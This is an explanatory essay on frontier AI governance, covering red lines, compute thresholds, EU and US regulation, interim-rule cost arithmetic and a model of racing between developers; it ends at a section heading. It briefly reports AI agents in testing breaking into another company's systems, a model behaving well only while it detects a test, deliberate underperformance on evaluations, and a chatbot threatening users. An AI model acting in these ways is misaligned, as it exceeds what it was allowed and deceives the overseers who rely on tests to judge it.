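# Policies to avoid in governing frontier AI, and the case for red lines

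## What counts as a policy mistake, and what a red line is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build today's frontier systems, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These systems write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and many researchers fear that people will lose control of the systems. Governments and companies have responded with laws, pledges and pauses. Some of these responses may make matters worse, and much of the policy debate is about which ones. Another part is about red lines, which are things that nobody should do with frontier AI, or in building it, whatever the expected benefit.

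### Who governs frontier AI, and with what

Developers are the first to govern frontier AI, because they decide what to train and what to release. They do this through company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy describes dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model reaches them, but the company can change its policy.

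The European Union's AI Act bans some applications outright as an "unacceptable risk". In the United States, much of the activity is at state level. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The bills address problems as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI systems. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the possible targets of a law into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and warn that rules aimed further upstream are blunter. A restriction on chips, for example, affects hospitals that want them as well as frontier developers.

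States also act together. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can order a developer to stop. Many of the existing commitments are pledges. One of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

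### Four questions for spotting a mistake

A policy mistake is a choice by a government or developer that foreseeably leads to more risk, or less ability to correct course, than an available alternative would. A sensible rule that turns out badly through bad luck is not a mistake. The alternative must be something the decision-maker could have done at the time, so an ideal law that no legislature would pass does not count. Doing nothing is also a choice and can be a mistake, as can a policy that raises no risk today but leaves people less able to fix problems later.

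Four questions help identify policy mistakes before the results are known. Can a later government or board undo the policy? How will rivals respond to it? Who shaped it, and who benefits? What would show that it is failing?

How easily a policy can be undone depends partly on the instrument. A company can change its own policy in an afternoon, while a treaty may take a decade to amend. Instruments that are hard to change carry a risk of premature lock-in, which means fixing a rule, institution or technical assumption in a form that is hard to undo before enough is known. Even when a rule is easy to repeal, repealing it may not reverse its effects. A legislature can repeal a lax rule on the security of model files, but it cannot recall a model that thieves have already copied.

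Rivals matter because of race dynamics, in which each developer or state cuts safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and it later gave this as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If only careful developers hold back, less careful ones may take the lead. Between countries, though, restraint could slow the rival too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs). The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, and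 the paper describes its proposals as tentative.

Asking who gains from a policy is a way to look for regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that his company's support for regulation brings this accusation. The accusation proves little by itself, because an expensive safety test may suit a large company that can afford it and still be a good test. The question is whether a cheaper or more open rule would have protected the public equally well.

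The last question, about signs of failure, is harder to answer for frontier AI than for most subjects. A policy against a rare catastrophe will look successful for years whether or not it works, because the catastrophe is unlikely in any given year. Policymakers therefore need to decide in advance what else to monitor, such as near misses or the results of capability evaluations (tests that show whether an AI system's abilities have reached a level of concern).

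### Critics who fear opposite mistakes

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at Texas Law, fears laws that are passed early and stay in force. In a guest essay for Newsday, he imagines a St. Louis start-up in 2028 whose model detects pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. The model never leaves the laboratory because a state law drafted in 2025 requires every "automated decision system" to pass a yearly bias audit by outside experts, and there are not enough experts. The venture funding runs out and the founders move to Singapore.

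Frazier lists seven errors and gives a remedy for each. Three of them answer directly to the questions above:

- Legislators pass laws with no expiry date. He wants sunset clauses that force them to reassess a law once data arrive.
- They skip retrospective review. He wants independent studies on a fixed schedule, with automatic triggers for amendment when a law misses its objectives.
- They let the "usual suspects" (professors, lobbyists, Bay Area founders) dominate. He wants citizen panels and comment procedures that seek out other people.

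The remaining four concern scope, capacity and pace. Broad "tech-neutral" definitions treat diagnostic tools and chatbot toys alike, so Frazier would regulate by context. A market as large as California or New York can end up setting rules for the whole country, so he would limit states to regulating local deployment and leave interstate questions to Congress. (Preemption, a national law or order that stops lower levels of government from making their own rules, would impose that limit.) Agencies receive mandates without the staff to carry them out, so he would pay for staff before assigning the mandates, or at least at the same time. Legislators also confuse speed with progress. Frazier thinks the greatest danger is stopping innovation before anyone understands its benefits, and he would fund pilots and test beds instead.

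David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worries instead that rules will start too late in a system's life. His *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by CFG, argues that testing models between training and release is necessary but not enough to ensure safety. Some dangerous capabilities appear only after release, when people add tools to a model or train it further; removing a model's safeguards this way can cost as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. A model that fails its test still exists on the developer's computers, where someone can steal it or release it by accident. Competitive pressure makes these problems worse, and agents that keep learning after release drift away from the version that the testers saw. Janků therefore wants states to define which systems are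 too risky to develop at all, and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

Frazier's main evidence is an invented story about a medical tool under a bias law, which is not a close match for frontier AI. Exempting diagnostic software would prevent the disaster in his story without affecting a rule on frontier training. His mechanism is more interesting than his example because it also applies to Janků's proposal. If nobody yet knows how to give a safety guarantee before development, requiring one amounts to an indefinite ban, just as requiring an audit does when there are no auditors. Janků doesn't say what a guarantee would consist of. But Frazier has no reply to the case of the stolen model, since sunset clauses and retrospective reviews work only if legislators are still able to learn from the harm.

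Both writers appeal to irreversibility. Frazier argues that bad technology laws outlast the people who drafted them, and Janků argues that premature deployment could change society permanently. The main question is which is harder to reverse, and the answer probably varies from case to case. A law with an expiry date is easier to reverse than the theft of a dangerous model, but an entrenched agency may be harder to abolish than a flawed chatbot is to switch off.

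### Red lines, thresholds and ordinary rules

A red line is a prohibition set in advance that holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it in a given case. Most rules are more flexible. For example, a drug regulator weighs a medicine's benefits against its side effects, and a speed limit has exceptions for ambulances. A red line avoids leaving that judgment to someone who may be under pressure or have an interest in misjudging the benefits and harms. But it will sometimes forbid something that would have turned out well.

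A threshold is a measured level of computing power, capability or risk at which a stated duty begins. The duty may be light, such as filing a report. An early-warning line is a threshold set below a red line so there is time to act before anyone reaches the red line.

One current proposal has both a threshold and a prohibition. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In logarithmic form it is an average over the *N* tokens (words or fragments of words) in a passage:

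log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(token), where *p*(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.

Lower values mean better prediction, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. The prohibition would be a promise not to go past a threshold in that range. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

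The measurement itself is also open to dispute. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total of 84 on the sum above, but one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120. They score 0.84 and 0.70 per token, and only the second seems to have reached the window. Pachocki allowed for "other measurements", so the objection weakens a naive version of the limit more than the idea itself.

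A ban that ends when monitoring improves is still a red line while it lasts, provided that only safety reasons can justify lifting it. If a company could get an exemption by showing a large enough profit or national advantage, the ban would be an ordinary rule with a high threshold for exceptions.

### Two definitions in use

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a public appeal that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage. Its organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger defined a red line for the 25 researchers they interviewed as a "limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response" by developers or governments.

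A red line can be a prohibition or a trigger for government action. If a company builds an AI system that can do the research needed to build its own successor, it has broken a prohibition even if nobody reacts. Under a trigger, building the system may be legal, but a government should then take some major action, which the definition leaves unspecified. This difference affects how to interpret opinions about red lines. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed split over red lines, but they were judging a trigger for autonomous AI research. Someone could doubt the value of that trigger and still want a flat ban on AI control of nuclear weapons.

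"Red line" is better defined primarily as a prohibition than as a planned response. A government can add a planned response to a prohibition, but if it announces only the response, developers cannot tell whether they are allowed to cross the line.

### What a red line can bind

A red line can bind a use of AI, a system's behaviour or capability, or the conduct of a government or developer.

A ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI restricts how a model is used, so the same model may still be used to summarise intelligence reports. The *Global Call* lists this ban among its examples of red lines, and the United States and China have already agreed on the principle.

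The *Global Call* also lists a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This ban restricts what a system can do, so a system with that capability crosses the line whatever its owner's purposes.

OpenAI's rule for models above its critical level of cyber-offence requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Global Call*'s organisers cite this rule as an example of a red line on AI behaviour, but it seems misclassified, because it restricts OpenAI's conduct and only OpenAI can break it, by continuing development.

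Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, depends on what the red line restricts. To verify the nuclear ban, an inspector would need to know about military procedures. Verifying the ban on self-replication would require the results of a capability evaluation, and verifying OpenAI's rule would require knowing what the company is training. A red line on conduct could also, at least in principle, forbid a policy mistake, since a policy mistake is something a government or developer does.

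### The position in late 2026

OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since paused some training, and on 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei then called for law that blocks models at certain capability thresholds unless safety improves in step, though he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Governments are further apart than these two companies. Trump opposes broad restrictions and will soon face a Democratic Congress, The Straits Times reported.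 In mid-November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). A week earlier, at Emmanuel Macron's initiative, seven companies had signed a text that commits them to provide ways of interrupting their models, but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA said the text lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The *Global Call*'s deadline for an international agreement on red lines is the end of 2026.

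## Rules fixed too early and rules made too late

Frazier and Janków disagree about timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910 a city could have kept cars out of its centre without much trouble, but it had little reason to. By 1960 it had good reason to, but its car parks, its suburbs and a large motor industry depended on cars.

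Rules, like technologies, become harder to change as more people depend on them. A government that regulates early therefore has to guess both what the technology will do and how easily anyone will be able to correct the rule if that first guess is wrong.

### How a rule hardens

Statutes are hard to repeal because repeal needs a fresh majority and will be opposed by the groups that benefit from the law, some of which did not exist before it. For example, the EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to be assessed by outside bodies that national authorities have designated. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, adds a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each body is competent to assess. A firm that hires engineers and lawyers to work under those codes has a reason to defend them whether or not they improve safety.

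Agencies develop similar interests because their budgets and expertise grow around the duties they enforce. Their officials also have more to lose by dropping a rule that later proves necessary than by keeping one that proves useless.

Legislators copy each other, so a number that one government picks as a stopgap ends up in another government's law. Companies plan around it and lawyers learn to argue about it. This has already happened with limits on training compute.

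### The case of compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

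Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Its developer must then evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting above 10^26 operations. The model in the example would cross the European threshold but not the American one.

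Both thresholds rest on the belief that models become more capable mainly through more computing power in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text). Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this belief appealed to regulators. "Scaling laws" let developers predict roughly how good a model will be from the computing power and data used to train it. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which regulators can track, and only a few rich companies can afford them, so a compute threshold spares small firms and users. GPT-4 and similar models already met the European threshold, while the American one was ten times higher and aimed at later models. Both are round numbers near the frontier of 2023, and neither marks a point where a known danger begins.

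The weakness appeared when developers found another way to improve their models, by building "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more computing power for each question. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so for the model above, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. None of this counts as training, so a developer can reach the capability that worried legislators while staying below their training-compute threshold. Caputo thinks regulators could cover such gains only by stretching the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute quite far.

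Writing in January 2025, Caputo relied partly on disputed reports that returns from pretraining were shrinking. His argument doesn't depend on those reports being right, because a threshold on training compute becomes less accurate as soon as developers have another way to make models more capable, even if scaling up pretraining still works.

Besides missing dangerous models, the threshold can include ordinary ones. As computing gets cheaper, models that are no longer near the frontier pass 10^25. Observers in April 2026 expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

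The AI Act's drafters foresaw some of this. The Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology evolves, and the Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Understaffing may partly explain the delay. When the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

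American states have mostly kept the 10^26 threshold but changed how it applies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. This covers improvements from further training, but not from reasoning at the time of use. The Act also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, had the same compute and revenue tests. A revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is no better a measure of danger than compute, and a small laboratory with an efficient method could fall below both thresholds.

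Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, in January 2025, but its 10^26 threshold reappears in a federal bill of July 2026.

Compute thresholds may still be good enough to trigger a report, even if they are not nearly good enough to trigger a ban. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend them for light duties in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Requiring a company to register a model that turns out to be harmless only creates some unnecessary paperwork. Forbidding the model's release would be a much more serious mistake, and Casper and colleagues accept that a law with that power needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change.

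### What the EU postponed in July 2026

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems went wrong in a different way, because legislators set a date for compliance before anyone had written the technical standards explaining how to comply. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. These rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and products such as medical devices and lifts, so they are not specifically about frontier AI.

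The Omnibus postponed duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited the missing standards and authorities, and said that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without justification. Rules for general-purpose models stayed in force. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

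High-risk systems that reach the market during the sixteen-month postponement will remain exempt after it ends, unless their design changes significantly. A company needs to have lawfully sold only one unit before the new date to keep selling the same design without meeting the duties. Systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline. The new dates are also fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, so the EU could face the same problem again in 2027.

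Critics of early regulation can cite the Omnibus as proof that the EU legislated before it was ready. But it also counts against the fear that laws never change, since the EU amended the Act within two years of its entry into force. Besides loosening the Act, the Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

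In 2024 Colorado passed the first general state law on AI, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In May 2026 he signed a narrower replacement, before the original law's main duties had taken effect.

In both places legislators acted before the duties applied, so no company had been through an assessment and no agency had spent years enforcing the rules. These cases are good evidence that a government can correct a law before companies have to comply, but weak evidence about a law that companies have obeyed for five years, when hardening should be strongest.

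### Preemption as a lock-in of no rules

A government can also lock in the absence of rules. Congress does this when it preempts state regulation of AI without setting a national rule in its place. If that turns out to be a mistake, the states cannot respond until Congress acts again, and they began legislating because it had not acted.

The broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican lawmakers circulated new language in November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress did not enact it.

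The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

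In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the preemption covered state laws on AI development. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

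On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Even so, two of the three speakers at a debate on 1 December did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

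Federal pressure may have had some effect without any statute. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that HB 286 was "unfixable", and the bill died there after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its law while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over it, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits don't fully explain that decision, since Polis already had doubts about the law.

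The case for a single national rule is serious. At the December debate Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, mentioned state laws that require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the information they would need to do so. He said such inconsistencies burden smaller businesses most. That is a reason for Congress to write a standard, but not for banning state laws before one exists. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked for a federal framework that includes safety testing and leaves state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

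How much a freeze locks in depends on its length and on how fast the technology moves. A three-year freeze is easier to recover from than a ten-year one, but Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, said at the debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Floor preemption avoids the freeze but creates its own lock-in, because no state could relax a federal minimum that turned out to be useless. Courts could also take years to decide which state laws count as more protective.

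### The case for waiting

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposed the moratorium but thinks it is too early for comprehensive regulation. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, written just after the Senate vote, describes the AI Act as repeatedly aimed at where the technology had just been. The drafters first targeted deployed systems, but then general-purpose models became the main concern. The drafters added compute thresholds and duties before release, but then developers turned to reasoning at the time of use and to more gradual releases. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had the same problem with its compute thresholds.

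Waiting helps only if the uncertainty will clear up in time. Leicht looks for signs a government could use to time its action and finds no good ones. The location of computing power doesn't reveal much, because the same chips can serve many kinds of AI. Research breakthroughs sometimes become public only when a product is ready. Effects on jobs and growth are easy to measure but come late, and a sudden jump in capability could cause harm before the quarterly figures are out. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and here the period between "too early" and "too late" may be very short.

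Leicht considers two ways around this difficulty. A government can pass rules that make sense whatever form AI takes, such as reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers. He supports these but thinks they are too small for the problem, and that legislators will not rally behind a tiny remedy for a huge danger. Alternatively, a government can pass a law now that takes effect only under a stated condition. He expects the condition to be either vague, such as the judgement of an expert panel, or so specific that developers can game it. For example, they might make a model underperform on the deciding test. The politician who passes such a law also gets little credit, since it does nothing at first.

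People who favor waiting also often cite environmental review. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them, but not to choose the greener option. Opponents can sue on the ground that a study was incomplete, and a court can hold up the project until the agency redoes the study. Critics say opponents have used such suits, under this Act and state versions such as California's, to delay wind farms, railways and dense housing. If so, laws meant to protect the environment have slowed projects that many environmentalists want. Researchers disagree about how much of the delay comes from review and how much from money, local politics and other permits.

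This story is worrying for frontier AI because the original requirement was so modest. Congress asked for a study, and the courts and litigants turned it into an obstacle. A similar law on AI could delay a security fix or a safety tool as easily as a dangerous model.

### The reply that waiting has costs

Casper and colleagues wrote before Leicht and were arguing against other people. Newsom had said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, most of them academics, asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that under this standard, inaction counts as neutral, even though it also affects what people will later know.

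Their argument begins with biases in the evidence. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Testing whether a model makes openly racist statements is simple, but detecting subtle associations is much harder. A long run without accidents can also mislead people, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

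Casper and colleagues compare three similar calls for more evidence: a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047. The similarity shows that people can use such calls to cause delay, but not that those who make them now are wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong data linking smoking to cancer, which the tobacco industry was disputing. Nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe, and honest researchers disagree about its probability.

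The best part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, and process rules, which limit how the developer does it, for example by requiring a risk assessment. Casper and colleagues grant that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, and the United States and Britain had one each.

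On this point Casper and colleagues are close to Leicht, who also favours transparency rules. It remains disputed whether process rules impose as little burden as Casper and colleagues suppose. They call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible", and for registration alone that seems right. But environmental review is also a process rule, and it became burdensome because an incomplete document could stop a project and outsiders could sue over it. A reporting duty for frontier AI remains a light burden if a late or flawed report leads to a fine or a demand for a better one while the developer's work continues. But it becomes a substantive rule, without anyone having decided that it should, if a court can halt a training run over a missing paragraph.

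### An interim rule in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers can compare acting now, waiting, and doing something in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a planned kind of AI system would cause severe harm, at a cost of 100. A permanent strict rule costs 30. An interim rule costs 8, and only if the danger proves real does the government make it strict, at a further cost of 30.

| Policy | Cost if the danger is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
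|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Permanent strict rule | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Interim rule | 8 + 30 = 38 | 8 | 14 |

The interim rule leads to the smallest loss. The calculation assumes that both rules prevent the harm, that nobody can stop it later without either rule, and that the interim period is long enough to find out whether the danger is real.

Now let *q* be the chance that an interim rule hardens into the strict one even though the danger was not real. This adds 0.8 × *q* × 30, so the expected cost becomes:

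14 + 24*q*

The interim rule beats doing nothing only when 14 + 24*q* is less than 20, or when *q* is below 25%. Critics of early regulation are therefore right that hardening can make a modest first step worse than doing nothing. On these numbers, someone who believes that temporary rules usually become permanent should prefer no rule.

But the result depends heavily on the size of the harm, and also on its probability. If the harm costs 1,000 instead of 100, doing nothing has an expected cost of 200, and the interim rule beats it even if hardening is certain. Hardening then matters only for the choice between the interim rule and the permanent one, and the interim rule has the lower expected cost until *q* reaches two-thirds. With the original costs but a 30% chance of harm, the interim rule beats doing nothing as long as *q* is below about 62%. With a 10% chance of harm, it never does.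 Leicht and Casper and colleagues could agree about how laws harden and still favor different policies because they disagree about how large or likely the harm is.

An interim rule can fail in the opposite way too. Let *r* be the chance that the danger is real but the government lets the interim rule lapse without replacing it. The cost in that case is 108 instead of 38, which adds 0.2 × *r* × 70, or 14*r*. The full expected cost is then:

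14 + 24*q* + 14*r*

### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable thresholds

The sunset clauses that Frazier recommends are the usual remedy for hardening. They require a rule's supporters to find a majority to renew it, instead of requiring its opponents to find one to repeal it. This lowers the chance of hardening, *q*, but raises the chance that the rule lapses by mistake, *r*. Suppose an interim rule without an expiry date has a 30% chance of hardening and no chance of lapsing by mistake. Its expected cost is 21.2, slightly worse than doing nothing. If an expiry date cuts *q* to 10% and raises *r* to 20%, the expected cost is 19.2, slightly better than doing nothing. If *r* rises to 30% instead, the expected cost is 20.6, and the rule is no longer better than doing nothing.

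Laws with sunset clauses sometimes lapse by mistake. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects American companies that share information about cyberattacks, was set to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time. GovTech reported that the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would extend it to 2035. Sunset clauses can also fail when legislators renew a law every few years without studying it. And a company that expects a rule to expire soon may wait it out.

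A review date is gentler because the law stays in force during the review. The AI Act's list of banned practices is subject to regular review, and the new bans in the Omnibus show that legislators can add to it within two years. But a review has no force if nobody has to act on it. Under California's frontier law, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, but only the legislature can change them. This arrangement keeps *r* low but does little about *q*, because the old rule stays in place if the legislature is too busy to act.

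Letting an agency change the number avoids going back to the legislature, and is probably the most useful of these remedies in such a fast-moving field. The Commission's unfinished threshold review shows how it can still fail. An agency may have the power and a legal duty to use it, but too few staff to work out what the new number should be. Companies also want a number they can plan around, and every update makes planning harder. In the United States, an agency can also lose the power. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to replace its stopgap thresholds with better ones, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

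The Commission could change the 10^25 threshold every year and still miss capability that comes from reasoning at the time of use, because the threshold measures only training compute. It would need to add other indicators, which the Act allows. It would also need to reach systems that are not on the market. Internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act, according to Huijts in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, and OpenAI's agents were in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

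The parts of an interim rule can have different lifetimes. Registration and incident reporting impose little burden and produce evidence for later decisions, so there is a good case for making them permanent. Limits on training or release are more burdensome and do more damage if they become entrenched, so they should expire unless legislators renew them. If the legislature then deadlocks, the limits lapse, but regulators can still see what developers are building. For an adjustable threshold, the law could require the agency to publish a decision every year on whether to keep the number, with reasons, and let outsiders sue if it fails to. This would bring back some of the litigation that made environmental review so slow, but a lawsuit over a missing decision would delay only the agency's work.

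## Policies that speed up a race

The interim-rule calculation did not include rivals. In practice, a government that limits training has to consider whether it is giving up a lead. Politicians and developers often cite this worry when they decline to slow down, and it can be a good reason. But a policy meant to keep a country or company ahead can also make its rival hurry, so that both take more risk and neither gains an advantage.

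### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

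A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It compares two payoffs:

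- If it stays behind, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
- If it overtakes, it gets almost *s* − *D*, which is its own chance of success.

Staying behind is at least as good when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 it gives:

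| Enmity *e* | Highest safety the leader can afford | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.36 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win. If the leader chooses 0.5, both options are worth 0.3 and the follower has no reason to overtake. The follower never wins, but the leader lowers its own safety to keep the follower from overtaking.

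A policy can therefore lower the risk by widening the leader's margin or by making losing matter less to the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study one way of making losing matter less, a promise by firms to share extreme profits.

### More teams and more information

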